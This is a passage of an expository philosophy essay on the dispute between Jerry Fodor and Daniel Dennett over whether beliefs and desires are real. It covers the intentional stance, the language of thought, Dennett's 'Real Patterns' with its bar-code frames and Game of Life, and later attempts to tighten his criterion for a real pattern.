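# Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett on whether beliefs and desires are real

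## Two theories of belief, tested on a chess program

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the American philosophers of mind Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) and Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) disagreed about what beliefs and desires are. Fodor, who taught at MIT and later at Rutgers, did much to establish the view that thinking is computation over symbols in the brain. Dennett, who taught at Tufts, based his theory on how people interpret and predict one another.

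Fodor and Dennett asked what makes it true that something believes or wants anything. When Mary walks to the refrigerator, we might explain it by saying that she believed there was orange juice inside and wanted some. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude (believing, wanting, fearing) towards a proposition, which a "that" clause can express. The proposition is the state's content. Philosophers call a state with content "intentional", which here does not mean "deliberate".

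Fodor and Dennett both accepted that talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour very well. Fodor's favourite illustration, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes at length, is a telephone call. A stranger in Arizona asks him to lecture next Tuesday, and Fodor says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, he and the stranger turn up at the same airport. If Fodor fails to appear, the airline is more likely to be at fault than the theory the stranger used to predict his behaviour. Dennett protested in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) that he had "tirelessly sung the praises" of this kind of prediction.

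Fodor and Dennett disagreed about why we can predict what people do from their beliefs and desires. Fodor held that people have inner states with definite contents, and that these states cause what people do. He called this view intentional realism. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, whatever is going on inside it.

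### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett set out his view in *Intentional Systems* (1971) by asking how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called "stances".

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's reply from the laws of nature and the actual state of the hardware, tracing the energy of each input through the circuits until the reply is printed. This would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for any person to calculate. People keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.

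A prediction from the design stance does not depend on what the machine is made of. A player who knows the program can predict its move by following the instructions by hand. The parts treated as basic may be as small as transistors and switches or as large as whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. At either level, the prediction holds only if every part works.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to ask what a good player would do in the machine's position. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The predictor attributes goals to the machine (checkmate, winning pieces, defence, each with some weight), notes the constraints (the rules and the starting position), attributes information about the state of play, and works out the most rational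 move given these. The information can be detailed. For example, the prediction may change if the machine has information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead or has a weakness for swapping knights and bishops.

Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. Like predictions from the design stance, they can fail if the machine malfunctions, but they can also fail if it is poorly designed. The predictor may also get the machine's goals wrong or be worse at chess than the machine. Dennett said that the method's success despite these risks is a measure of how well the programmers have done their job.

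Once the machine is described as having information and goals, it is easy to call these its beliefs and desires. Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the machine really has them, since the calculation gives the same result whether one speaks of beliefs or of an "information-store". In his view, a player who refuses on principle to take the intentional stance will just keep losing to the machine. The choice of stance depends on the job. The same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

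The method also works for animals because natural selection, like a competent programmer, tends to produce good designs. If a mouse faces a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. We assume that it can see both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, and we work out the sensible thing for it to do. Philosophers later disputed whether such predictions require an assumption of rationality.

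Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978, in paperback 1981), a collection of seventeen essays, opens with the 1971 paper and gives the idea a general form. Dennett held that *x* believes that snow is white if and only if one can predict *x*'s behaviour by attributing that belief to *x*. This was his account of what two creatures have in common when both believe that snow is white, and he doubted two other accounts. One school of philosophers held that the creatures' brains are in the same physical state. Dennett found this as unlikely as a single physical description that fits a grandfather clock, a digital wristwatch and a sundial whenever all three show ten o'clock. A second school held that the creatures are in the same state of the same abstract program. He doubted that too, because there is no more reason to expect two people with different histories to share a program than to share a brain chemistry.

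Dennett admitted that this looks blatantly circular. He defended it by analogy with Turing machines, the abstract computers of mathematical logic. Two devices built from quite different materials are in the same logical state when a single system of description predicts the behaviour of both and assigns both to that state. Nobody requires the devices to share a deeper physical property. Dennett thought that belief talk also needs no further foundation if there are rules for attributing beliefs and the attributions predict behaviour.

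Two robots in the same book show most clearly how little this commits him to. The philosopher Stephen Stich discusses them in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). Ruth's internal processes match those of a human being, Mary, as closely as you like. Sally produces the same actions as Ruth by a different computational strategy, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to the robots predicts the actions of both equally well, so by Dennett's test Sally has those beliefs if Ruth does. Stich therefore classed Dennett as an instrumentalist, someone who treats talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction that need not refer to anything inside the believer. Dennett had called himself an instrumentalist, though he later backed away from the label.

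### Beliefs as sentences in the head

On Fodor's theory, Sally's claim would depend on what was inside her. He argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that the best psychological theories of the day already treated the mind as working on inner representations, and that this was good reason to believe such representations exist. Klempner's *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (1997) quotes Fodor's central formula, that to have a propositional attitude is to be "in some computational relation to an internal representation".

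On this hypothesis, the representations form a language called Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they are put together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an example. A thinker has one Mentalese sentence meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and together they cause a third, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. The hypothesis holds that thinking is a chain of such events in the brain.

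The same sentence can serve as a belief, a desire, a fear or a hope, depending on its causal role. In a metaphor philosophers take from Stephen Schiffer, believing something means having a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box", and wanting it means having the sentence in one's "desire box". A sentence counts as being in the belief box if it serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. A farmer in a drought may have "it is raining" in his desire box for weeks, but he will reach for a coat only once the sentence enters his belief box.

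One of Fodor's reasons for thinking that the inner symbols are like sentences comes from Alan Turing, who showed how a machine could transform symbols by their shape alone and still derive only truths from truths. A device that has "if John ran, then Mary swam" and "John ran" can produce "Mary swam" without access to the words' meanings. If thoughts have this kind of structure, a mechanical process can also be rational. Another reason is that people who can think one thing can usually think related things. Anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John, as one would expect if the two beliefs are built from the same parts.

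By the time of *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor held that a creature has a propositional attitude if and only if it stands in a matching relation to a mental representation. Chandler (2000) quotes both directions of this claim in *On Being Inexplicit*. On this view, a creature has a belief exactly when the matching symbol is in its belief box.

Fodor and Dennett disagree because Fodor's first claim rules out a belief with no matching symbol, and Dennett thought he had come across one. Otherwise, they might just have been answering different questions, as in a joke that Dennett borrowed from Fodor and Klempner retells. Asked why the cereal Wheaties is the breakfast of champions, a dietician answers that it contains vitamins, and a philosopher of a certain school answers that a fair number of champions eat it. Both can be right, since the dietician has given a cause and the philosopher has said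 what the phrase means. In the same way, Dennett could have been saying what it is to have a belief while Fodor said what machinery produces one.

### The queen that comes out early

The example comes from Dennett's review of *The Language of Thought* ("Critical Notice", *Mind*, 1977), reprinted in *Brainstorms* as "A Cure for the Common Code?". The designer of a chess program had criticized a rival's program to him by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because anyone who plays against the program can count on chasing its queen around the board. The program contains many explicit representations, but none of them means anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerges from processes that serve other purposes. Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between beliefs and inner workings in people.

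In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins worked out several ways a program could bring its queen out early without an instruction to do so. Suppose it examines possible moves piece by piece, starting with the lowest-rated pieces, and turns to a higher-rated piece only when it has found no acceptable move with a lower one. That should keep the queen back until the position calls for her. But suppose the programmer also designed the move-scoring routine for the middle and end of the game, and gave a lot of weight to aggressiveness. Few aggressive moves are available early in a game, so moves by pawns, knights and bishops score poorly, and the program rejects them and turns to the queen. The two rules together bring her out far too soon, though neither rule is about moving her early.

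In another of Cummins's versions, the program follows poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only a queen move can protect the knights. Cummins remarked that if anyone has the goal of drawing out the queen here, it is the opponent. He also considered a program that contains the instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. Even then, he argued, the system merely executes the instruction without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The instruction may exist as text on a disk, but the software that runs the chess program, not the chess-playing system, reads that text.

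These mechanisms would produce different moves if the circumstances changed. Against a weak opponent who never harassed the knights, the second version would keep its queen at home. The first version would do so if a lesser piece had a sufficiently aggressive move. The program with the plain instruction would bring its queen out regardless. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" describes all of these programs equally well. That description is enough for a player to win games against any of them, but it doesn't help predict what they would do under conditions nobody has tried yet.

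Cummins took a position between the two camps. He agreed with Dennett that it is common and useful to describe a system by contents that it doesn't explicitly represent, but he denied that such descriptions report beliefs. He thought a belief has to be available to the system that has it. The program's representations of the pieces' positions meet this condition, because the program can use them as premises in its reasoning and, if it learns, revise them in light of the evidence. It has no representation about early queen moves that it can use or revise in this way.

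Dennett later put the distinction between explicit and tacit representation in his own terms. Chandler quotes his 1982 definition, under which a system represents information explicitly when it has a physical structure in the right place inside it, the structure has a meaning, and the system has a mechanism for reading it. A system represents information tacitly when it acts in accordance with that information but contains no structure that expresses it. For example, a pocket calculator conforms to the rules of arithmetic without looking them up.

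Fodor answered in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*. He conceded that, in a sense, you have long believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though you had probably never considered the matter and had no sentence about it in your belief box. He therefore restricted his theory to what he called core cases, in which the attitude is an actual episode in the causal process that leads to further thoughts or to action. Once someone raises the question about Jupiter and you judge the answer, the belief becomes a core case, and the theory requires a symbol for it.

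Fodor defended the restriction by comparing beliefs with water. People used to apply the word "water" to all sorts of liquid, and chemistry then showed that H₂O was responsible for quenching thirst and for water's other familiar effects. We still call the liquid in a muddy pond water, though we know it is impure. Science often narrows an everyday word like this without showing that the word referred to nothing. In Fodor's view, talk of beliefs explains behaviour where inner states with content cause it, and other uses are derivative. He summarised his position in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

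Fodor distinguished the representations that a mind works on from the rules by which it works on them. The rules may be written down inside the system or simply built into how it operates, as the rules of deduction are for most people who reason correctly without ever having seen one stated. A system must have a symbol for a rule only if consulting that rule is a step in the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this point to the chess program, which represents the position on the board and perhaps some rules for moving the pieces, but never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early. Fodor's theory therefore doesn't require the program to have a symbol for that rule.

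In a footnote, Fodor added the example of planets. They move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but no state that represents those laws has any part in moving them, so planets do not know or believe the laws. The example puts some pressure on Dennett, because planets would have tacit beliefs if acting in accordance with a rule were enough. His account requires more. In 1971 he recommended the intentional stance where there is reason to assume good design and where prediction from the other stances is impractical. Planets have no design, and physics predicts their motion very well. Chandler makes a similar reply on Dennett's behalf, arguing that a planet's motion has no function, so the planet does not rely on the truth of Kepler's laws to perform one.

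I think Fodor's reply protects his theory but makes it less informative. Chandler's dry summary is that attributions of belief pick out relations to mental representations, except when they don't. If a core case is defined as one in which an inner state with content causes the behaviour, we learn little from being told that core cases involve such states. Fodor's slogan does go further, because it requires the content to be explicit. Someone could refute it by finding a state inside a creature that has a content and causes behaviour because of that content, but doesn't represent it explicitly. But for science to vindicate ordinary belief talk, a large share of the beliefs we attribute to one another must be core cases. If most of them turn out to be like the chess program's belief about its queen, Fodor's theory hardly covers what the man in Arizona was relying on.

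Dennett showed that an attribution can be true to the pattern of a system's behaviour, and can help someone win games, with no matching sentence inside the system. One remark about one chess program could not establish that human beliefs are generally like that. Dennett said he saw no reason to expect people to be different, but this is an expectation about psychology, as open to test as Fodor's.

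### Why the predictions come true

Fodor had attacked Dennett's position directly some years before he discussed the queen, in "Three Cheers for Propositional Attitudes" (1979, revised in 1981). Dennett recalled in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991) that the essay was aimed at him and his "irrealist" treatment of stances. Realists and instrumentalists differ here in how they explain successful prediction. If beliefs are only devices for calculating, the man in Arizona is using fictions to predict Fodor's arrival, yet Fodor still walks off the plane on the right afternoon. A realist can explain this easily, because the states in the calculation exist and caused Fodor to board. An instrumentalist who says only that the method works has not explained why it works.

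Klempner traces another argument for inner causes to the philosopher Donald Davidson. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. A woman might believe there is gold in the west and also have a tiresome brother in the east. Either fact would make it rational for her to set out. If she went for the gold, Davidson held, what makes that true is that her wish for gold caused her to go and her wish to escape her brother did not. A prediction that she will leave on Monday does not show which reason she acted on. A follower of Dennett can reply that other predictions do, such as whether she would unpack on hearing that the gold had run out. That seems right, but a realist will still ask what about her now makes one of those predictions true and the other false. Fodor firmly rejected the idea that nothing inside her does. He wrote in a later essay that if his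 wanting is not literally responsible for his reaching, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world".

Dennett had his own explanation of why the intentional stance works. It works on chess computers because programmers have made them good at chess, and on mice because bad designs for mice tend to die out. This explains why their behaviour fits the predictions, but not how a given machine or mouse manages to behave so sensibly, a question Dennett was content to leave to those who study the mechanism. The reason may lie in his example of the two robots. If the same attributions predict Ruth and Sally equally well, then a program that only Ruth has cannot be what makes the predictions succeed. Fodor could accept this and still insist that each robot must have inner symbols of some kind with the right contents. The example does not show that the predictions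 would still succeed if neither robot had such symbols.

In his 1988 review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett complained that Fodor still had no argument from the usefulness of belief talk to realism about beliefs. Everyone in the debate agreed that we cannot do without such talk, but where Dennett had expected an argument from that premise, he found tactical advice: we cannot give beliefs up, because we do not know how to, so we had better try to hold on to them. He rather liked the advice. He thought biologists had learned a great deal by treating Mendel's genes as real items written out in DNA, even if the details later suggested that nothing in the cell quite matches the classical gene. Psychologists might do as well by treating beliefs as real, and they could always retreat to instrumentalism afterwards.

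He also noticed that the position leaves open whether common sense would be vindicated if science found inner states that have content and cause behaviour but are not much like beliefs and desires. Fodor was more relaxed about this than his rhetoric suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the everyday standards for counting beliefs as the same or different might be too vague for science, and he left it to research to determine which states with content a mature psychology would recognise. But he would not give up the claim that such states exist and cause behaviour.

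## When a pattern counts as real: noisy bar codes and the Game of Life

Fodor charged that Dennett had turned beliefs into useful fictions. Dennett answered most fully in his article *Real Patterns* (1991), where he looked for a position between the view that beliefs are things in the head and the view that there are no beliefs.

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody will find by taking the chair apart, but it helps us work out whether the chair will tip over. The comparison had not settled whether beliefs are real, because critics disagreed about whether centres of gravity are. Peter Smith took them to be useful simplifications that are strictly speaking false, while Fred Dretske took them to be real, and each thought he was objecting to Dennett.

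Dennett wanted to know what makes some abstract objects worth taking seriously, rather than whether abstract objects exist in general, and he approached the question through the idea of a pattern. If abstract objects exist, then so does "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he ever lost. That point is as precise as a centre of gravity but useless.

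### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, so the frame shows five black squares separated by white gaps, a pattern he called "bar code". His program then corrupted some of the dots. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) recreates the frames with noise from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F. Frames A and C both have 25% noise, but different dots are wrong. The squares are almost perfect in D, easy to see in A, and gone in F.

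To decide whether bar code is really there in a frame, Dennett imagined sending the frame to someone else. The crudest method is to send the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett used the same idea to define a real pattern, which exists if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

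Naming the frames and sending a single letter for each would not work as a general code, because the code would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots. The longest names would then be as long as the bit map.

A sender who uses bar code describes the pattern once, in a few bits, and then corrects the wrong dots. If a proportion *p* of the dots are wrong and the errors fall at random, the best possible code needs on average about 900 × H(*p*) bits for the corrections, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Dennett instead listed the exceptions one by one ("dots 57, 88" and so on), which takes almost 10 bits per exception, since each must be picked out from 900 dots.

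| Dots wrong | Corrections with the best code | Corrections listed one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 73 bits | 88 bits |
| 10% (90 dots) | 422 bits | 883 bits |
| 25% (225 dots) | 730 bits | 2,208 bits |
| 50% (450 dots) | 900 bits | 4,416 bits |

The list stops being shorter than the bit map at about 92 exceptions, or just over 10% noise. If it were the only method, frames A and C would contain no pattern, although anyone can see one. Dennett wrote that the description of frame F would be only trivially longer than the bit map, which is true of the best code, but his list would be nearly five times as long. The list is longer than necessary partly because it puts the exceptions in an order, which the receiver doesn't need. A better code gives the number of wrong dots and then identifies which arrangement of that many errors occurred.

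Dennett's conclusion survives, because his criterion requires only that some shorter description exist. Finding one proves that there is a pattern, but if every attempt fails, someone may still find a better code. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, notes that the length of the shortest description is not computable, so no general procedure can settle the matter. He recommends adding the length of a model to the length of the corrections it needs, and choosing the model with the lowest total. He illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting each error as one bit for simplicity. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 errors. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits plus 2 errors, which makes it the best of the three models he compares. But repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string exactly,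 with 8 bits and no errors.

Frame F came from the same program as the others, but Dennett was reluctant to say that bar code is hidden in it. In his view, a pattern must be something an observer could in principle pick out, even if we can't. If we rewrote one of the noisy frames in hexadecimal digits, we would struggle to tell it from a random series, though the pattern would still be there. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are in random positions.

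Observers may also want different things from a pattern. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder on each prediction. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one. Jones can reply that he would be broke if his own pattern were an illusion. He may even be getting richer than Brown by placing more bets. Dennett thought both patterns were real.

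### From cells to chess

A row of squares is much simpler than a mind, so Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, as an intermediate example. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

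Three live cells in a horizontal line become three in a vertical line at the next tick, then switch back, and so on forever. A group of five live cells, the glider, cycles through several shapes and reappears after four ticks a little further along the diagonal. The cells themselves can't move, but anyone who watches the screen sees a glider travel across it and can predict where it will be without applying the rule to every cell. Another configuration, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

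Predictions made from the physical stance, using only the rule, are never wrong. Predicting from the design stance, in terms of gliders and eaters, is much quicker, but those predictions hold only if no stray debris gets in the way.

The saving in computation can be enormous. Enthusiasts proved that gliders and eaters could make up a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. The science writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10¹³ cells and fill a screen three kilometres across. Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer who didn't know this would see a haze of dots, but one who guessed it could follow the machine's symbols and states instead of tracking gliders. The observer could also work out White's best move and use it to predict which stream of gliders would appear next, without computing trillions of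 cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. This prediction can fail if debris breaks the machine or the program plays badly.

Dennett made a good case that a pattern in the Game of Life can be real and useful for prediction even though it consists only of cells. Fodor could accept all of this. A Turing machine that runs a chess program has symbols for the positions on the board and works through them step by step, which is the kind of process that the language of thought hypothesis places in the brain. Dennett's example therefore does not show that a pattern of belief could exist without inner symbols.

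Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, adds that the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading model of science. It has one basic level, and nobody can detect a glider except by looking at the cells. Scientists usually expect a real thing to show up in more than one kind of evidence. Some physicists accepted atoms only when quite different methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. This makes Fodor's insistence on finding beliefs in the brain as well as in behaviour look more reasonable.

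### Where the pattern comes from

Fodor and Dennett agreed that talk of beliefs picks out a pattern. On Dennett's account of their disagreement, Fodor expected to find the same pattern in the brain, with less noise. The behaviour we observe would be the output of an orderly process, blurred by slips and errors of observation. Dennett's program made the bar-code frames this way, so someone who inspected it would find a perfect alternation of ten black and ten white dots, with the noise added afterwards.

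Dennett then made a second set of frames by roughly the opposite process. He scattered black dots most densely along five vertical lines and gradually thinned them out on either side, which gave five blurred bands with no edges. He then applied a simple procedure that repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical strip at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step in the procedure specified an edge.

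Dennett thought beliefs might seem so definite because people have to use separate words to describe brain processes that may be complicated and continuous. The philosopher Paul Churchland compared a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. Dennett also argued that evolution and learning tend to favour good rules of thought. Behaviour may follow these rules even if they aren't written in the brain, just as a bird's wing works without containing a statement of the principles of aerodynamics.

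Brons points out that "noise" can mean either interference with a signal that was originally clean, as on a telephone line, or something present from the start, like the hiss on an old recording. In Dennett's first set of frames, the noise disturbs a pattern that was originally clean, but his argument about beliefs requires noise that was there from the start.

The second set of frames shows that a tidy pattern need not have a tidy source, but it doesn't show which kind of source human beliefs have. Dennett admitted that one could tell his two sets apart, because the first almost always has edges at exactly 10, 20 and 30 dots across, while the second often has them a dot to one side. He replied that it can be rational to ignore the difference and use the simpler description. That is good advice for someone placing bets, but Fodor wanted to know how the mind works, and for that purpose the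 displaced edges are the interesting part. Dennett concluded that Fodor's view went well beyond the evidence, but did not claim to have shown it false.

Some readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no effects. He answered with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would probably draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changes in its meaning predict the size of the crowd better than changes in its colour. He argued that anyone who has found such a predictive pattern has found a cause. Robinson (1995), in *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology*, was sympathetic to Dennett's position and saw insufficient reason to hold that beliefs are inner causes, but found this discussion of causation too brief to be satisfying. The example shows that meaning makes a difference across a population. It is less helpful for answering Davidson's question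 of which reason moved a woman who had two reasons to go west.

### Brown and Jones disagree about Ella

Dennett used his two gamblers, Brown and Jones, again to show how far he would take his view. This time they interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and both predict her behaviour well over the years. But their predictions sometimes differ, as when Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not.

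Suppose she does. Brown seems to have been proved right, but Jones can dismiss the case as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Each man wins some of the disputed cases, and there may be no pattern in the wins that would let either improve his theory. Dennett conceded that the evidence in Ella's last moments would favour Brown. But both men had agreed to ignore that level of detail in exchange for quick predictions, and consulting it earlier would have meant giving up the intentional stance. He also conceded that some interpretations are simply wrong, and that their defenders reveal this by inventing ever more elaborate excuses, but he denied that this must always happen. Two good interpretations might disagree for ever, with no deeper fact to settle which described her real beliefs.

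Donald Davidson had treated rival interpretations as harmless, like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the comparison failed because rival interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions of behavior, whereas changing the temperature scale doesn't change any prediction.

It is hard to call this realism about Ella's beliefs without qualification. Both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion, since each shortens the record of what she does. But Brown's and Jones's schemes may differ on whether she had already formed the intention a week before, and Dennett allowed that there may be nothing more to find out. Fodor would say that there is, because a sentence with that content either was or was not playing the part of an intention in her head. The example can't be used against Fodor, though, because Dennett himself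 wrote that such cases are possible only if Fodor's explanation of the pattern is wrong.

### Five grades of realism

Dennett arranged five philosophers by how real they took beliefs to be. Fodor came first, with "industrial-strength Realism", the view that beliefs are things in the head, like cells or viruses. Dennett called Davidson's realism regular strength and his own mild. Richard Rorty came next and, as Dennett read him, held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. Churchland was at the far end, because he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that everyone would give up the idea of beliefs.

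Against Rorty, Dennett remarked that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, only by selling them. Against Churchland, he said that a description in terms of neurons would make fewer errors but might be so cumbersome that hardly anyone would want it. Fodor and Churchland both thought that whether beliefs are real depends on what scientists find in the brain, though Fodor expected the findings to show that they are and Churchland expected the opposite.

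Dennett ended the article by declining to say whether his view was a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism. Two years later, in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he explained why he now disliked such labels. The philosopher Ned Block had once persuaded him to accept the name "instrumentalist", and he wrote "Never again". He still thought it sensible to be an instrumentalist about centres of gravity. But philosophers associate the word with a doctrine that gives electrons and even whales the same status as the Equator, and people assumed that any refutation of the doctrine refuted him too. He now thought that "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake, and he admitted that "irrealism" had been unfair to Rorty.

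The philosopher John Haugeland criticised the phrase "mild realism" and complained that Dennett used "pattern" in two senses. It could mean something an observer can recognise, or an arrangement in the data that exists regardless of any particular observer's abilities. Dennett replied that the mathematics of randomness unites the two senses, because any series that is not random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if we have to imagine the whole universe as the observer. He added that by "recognise" he had meant only that a system reacts differently when the pattern is present, whereas Haugeland had something richer in mind.

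The reply makes the definition consistent. But if the observer can be the whole universe, the link with observers no longer excludes anything, and compression alone determines which patterns are real. In 1991 that link was supposed to be what made patterns attractive to someone whose view fell between realism and instrumentalism.

### Attempts to tighten the criterion

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, thought that Dennett's compression-based notion of a pattern was too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. He also thought that Dennett avoided saying exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels below them. Several philosophers have since tried to strengthen the notion.

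In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse proposed that when a system really has a pattern, a short computer program can translate the system's states into it. With a sufficiently contrived dictionary, someone could read a game of chess into almost any display of flickering cells, but the dictionary would have to contain most of the game. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises the idea, the more complex the interpretation we need, the less real the pattern is likely to be. On this view, being real comes in degrees, and structure that the interpreter supplies doesn't count towards it.

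A regularity may also be an accident of one sample, so *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts a regularity as real only if it persists across different datasets from the same source. This brings the criterion closer to what gamblers need, since they have to predict the next frame as well as describe the last one.

Millhouse, Steve Petersen and Don Ross edited a volume on the subject, *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, which MIT Press published in 2026. Millhouse recalls in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could.

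McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks no criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones. He points out that we can split any set of data into any pattern we like plus a remainder. Oceanographers find many patterns in the height of the sea: a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and local variations from tides and winds. A pattern that one study treats as noise may be the signal in another. McAllister argues that compression fails as a criterion because the same pattern may compress one set of data but not a noisier one. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all are.

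Dennett would have accepted the first part of this. He asked whether a pattern is real in a particular set of data, and he accepted that bar code is real in frame A and absent from frame F, although the same program made both. McAllister wants patterns to be evidence of causes, so he needs an answer that doesn't change with the noise. His objection has more force against anyone who infers from a successful compression that one thing in the world corresponds to it.

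James Ladyman and Ross proposed a stricter test in 2007. Roughly, a pattern is not real if another real pattern yields the same predictions with less computation. This might settle some disputes like the one between Jones and Brown, but McAllister objects that it would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, chosen only for convenience. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, suggests that critics expect too much of a definition that was never meant to separate important patterns from perverse ones.

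The philosopher of physics David Wallace puts more weight on explanation. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), a preprint of his chapter for the volume, he says that a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, particularly for explanation and prediction. Physicists can describe a small box of water as about 10²⁴ atoms, or as a continuous fluid whose density and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. People still regard water as real even though none of the atoms is a fluid.

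Wallace saw that usefulness alone doesn't make a pattern real, because a fiction can be useful too. He answers that the mathematical structure doesn't depend on our purposes. Under the right conditions, the equations for the fluid follow from the equations for the atoms. Our purposes affect only the words we choose to describe that structure. Wallace tentatively applies this to the mind. If a theory that attributes beliefs accounts fairly reliably for what people do, then beliefs exist in the same way fluids do. Whether each belief matches some part of the brain is a further scientific question.

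This is the best defence Dennett's position has had, but it depends on how closely beliefs resemble fluids. Physicists can derive much of the behaviour of fluids from that of atoms, so they know why the higher-level description works. Wallace accepts that lower-level mechanisms must explain why the intentional stance works, and that scientists have at most suggestive fragments of a reduction of the mind to physics. Until they have more, nobody can rule out that the missing explanation will involve inner sentences.

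## Does ascribing beliefs presuppose rationality? Fodor and Lepore's paper and Dennett's reply

Dennett's method of predicting behavior needs only one large assumption, that the creature is rational, so he could leave the question of how belief works to scientists. If someone wants to stay dry and believes it is raining, we predict that they will take an umbrella because that is the rational thing to do. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* (1993), Fodor and Lepore argued that we can predict people's behavior from their beliefs and desires without assuming that they are rational. Ernest Lepore is a philosopher of language who taught with Fodor at Rutgers, and the paper adapts a chapter of their book *Holism* (1992). Dennett replied in *Back from the Drawing Board*, published in the same volume as their paper.

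According to Fodor and Lepore, Dennett rejects realism because he is an interpretivist, someone who thinks that what a creature believes depends in part on which interpretation of its behaviour works best. He therefore has to explain how interpretation enters into attributing beliefs. At the end of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described two schools of thought. Projectivists say that we attribute to a creature the beliefs we would have in its place, while normativists say that we attribute the beliefs it ought to have. Fodor and Lepore argued that if both schools are wrong, Dennett loses his reason for rejecting realism.

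Fodor and Lepore raised two brief objections to projectivism. On a projectivist analysis, when Smith says that John believes it is raining, he means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say "it's raining". But if Smith's three-year-old overhears him talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone from the rest, the child may correctly think that Smith has beliefs about it that the child could not express. The analysis makes this thought self-contradictory, because no state would normally cause the child to say such things. Second, a realist could accept the analysis, since it may simply be a fact that John is in that state.

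That left normativism, under which Fodor and Lepore distinguished four principles:

- **Truth:** an interpreter must represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true.
- **Coherence:** an interpreter must represent them as mostly coherent.
- **Closure:** an interpreter who credits a creature with a belief must also credit it with everything that follows from that belief.
- **Probity:** creatures with beliefs and desires mostly want what it would be good for them to have.

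Philosophers call the demand for truth and coherence the principle of charity. Closure is far more demanding, since it requires anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem. Dennett endorsed closure only as an idealisation. Fodor and Lepore found two arguments for these principles in his work, one from evolution and one from the conditions for successful prediction.

### Does evolution guarantee true beliefs?

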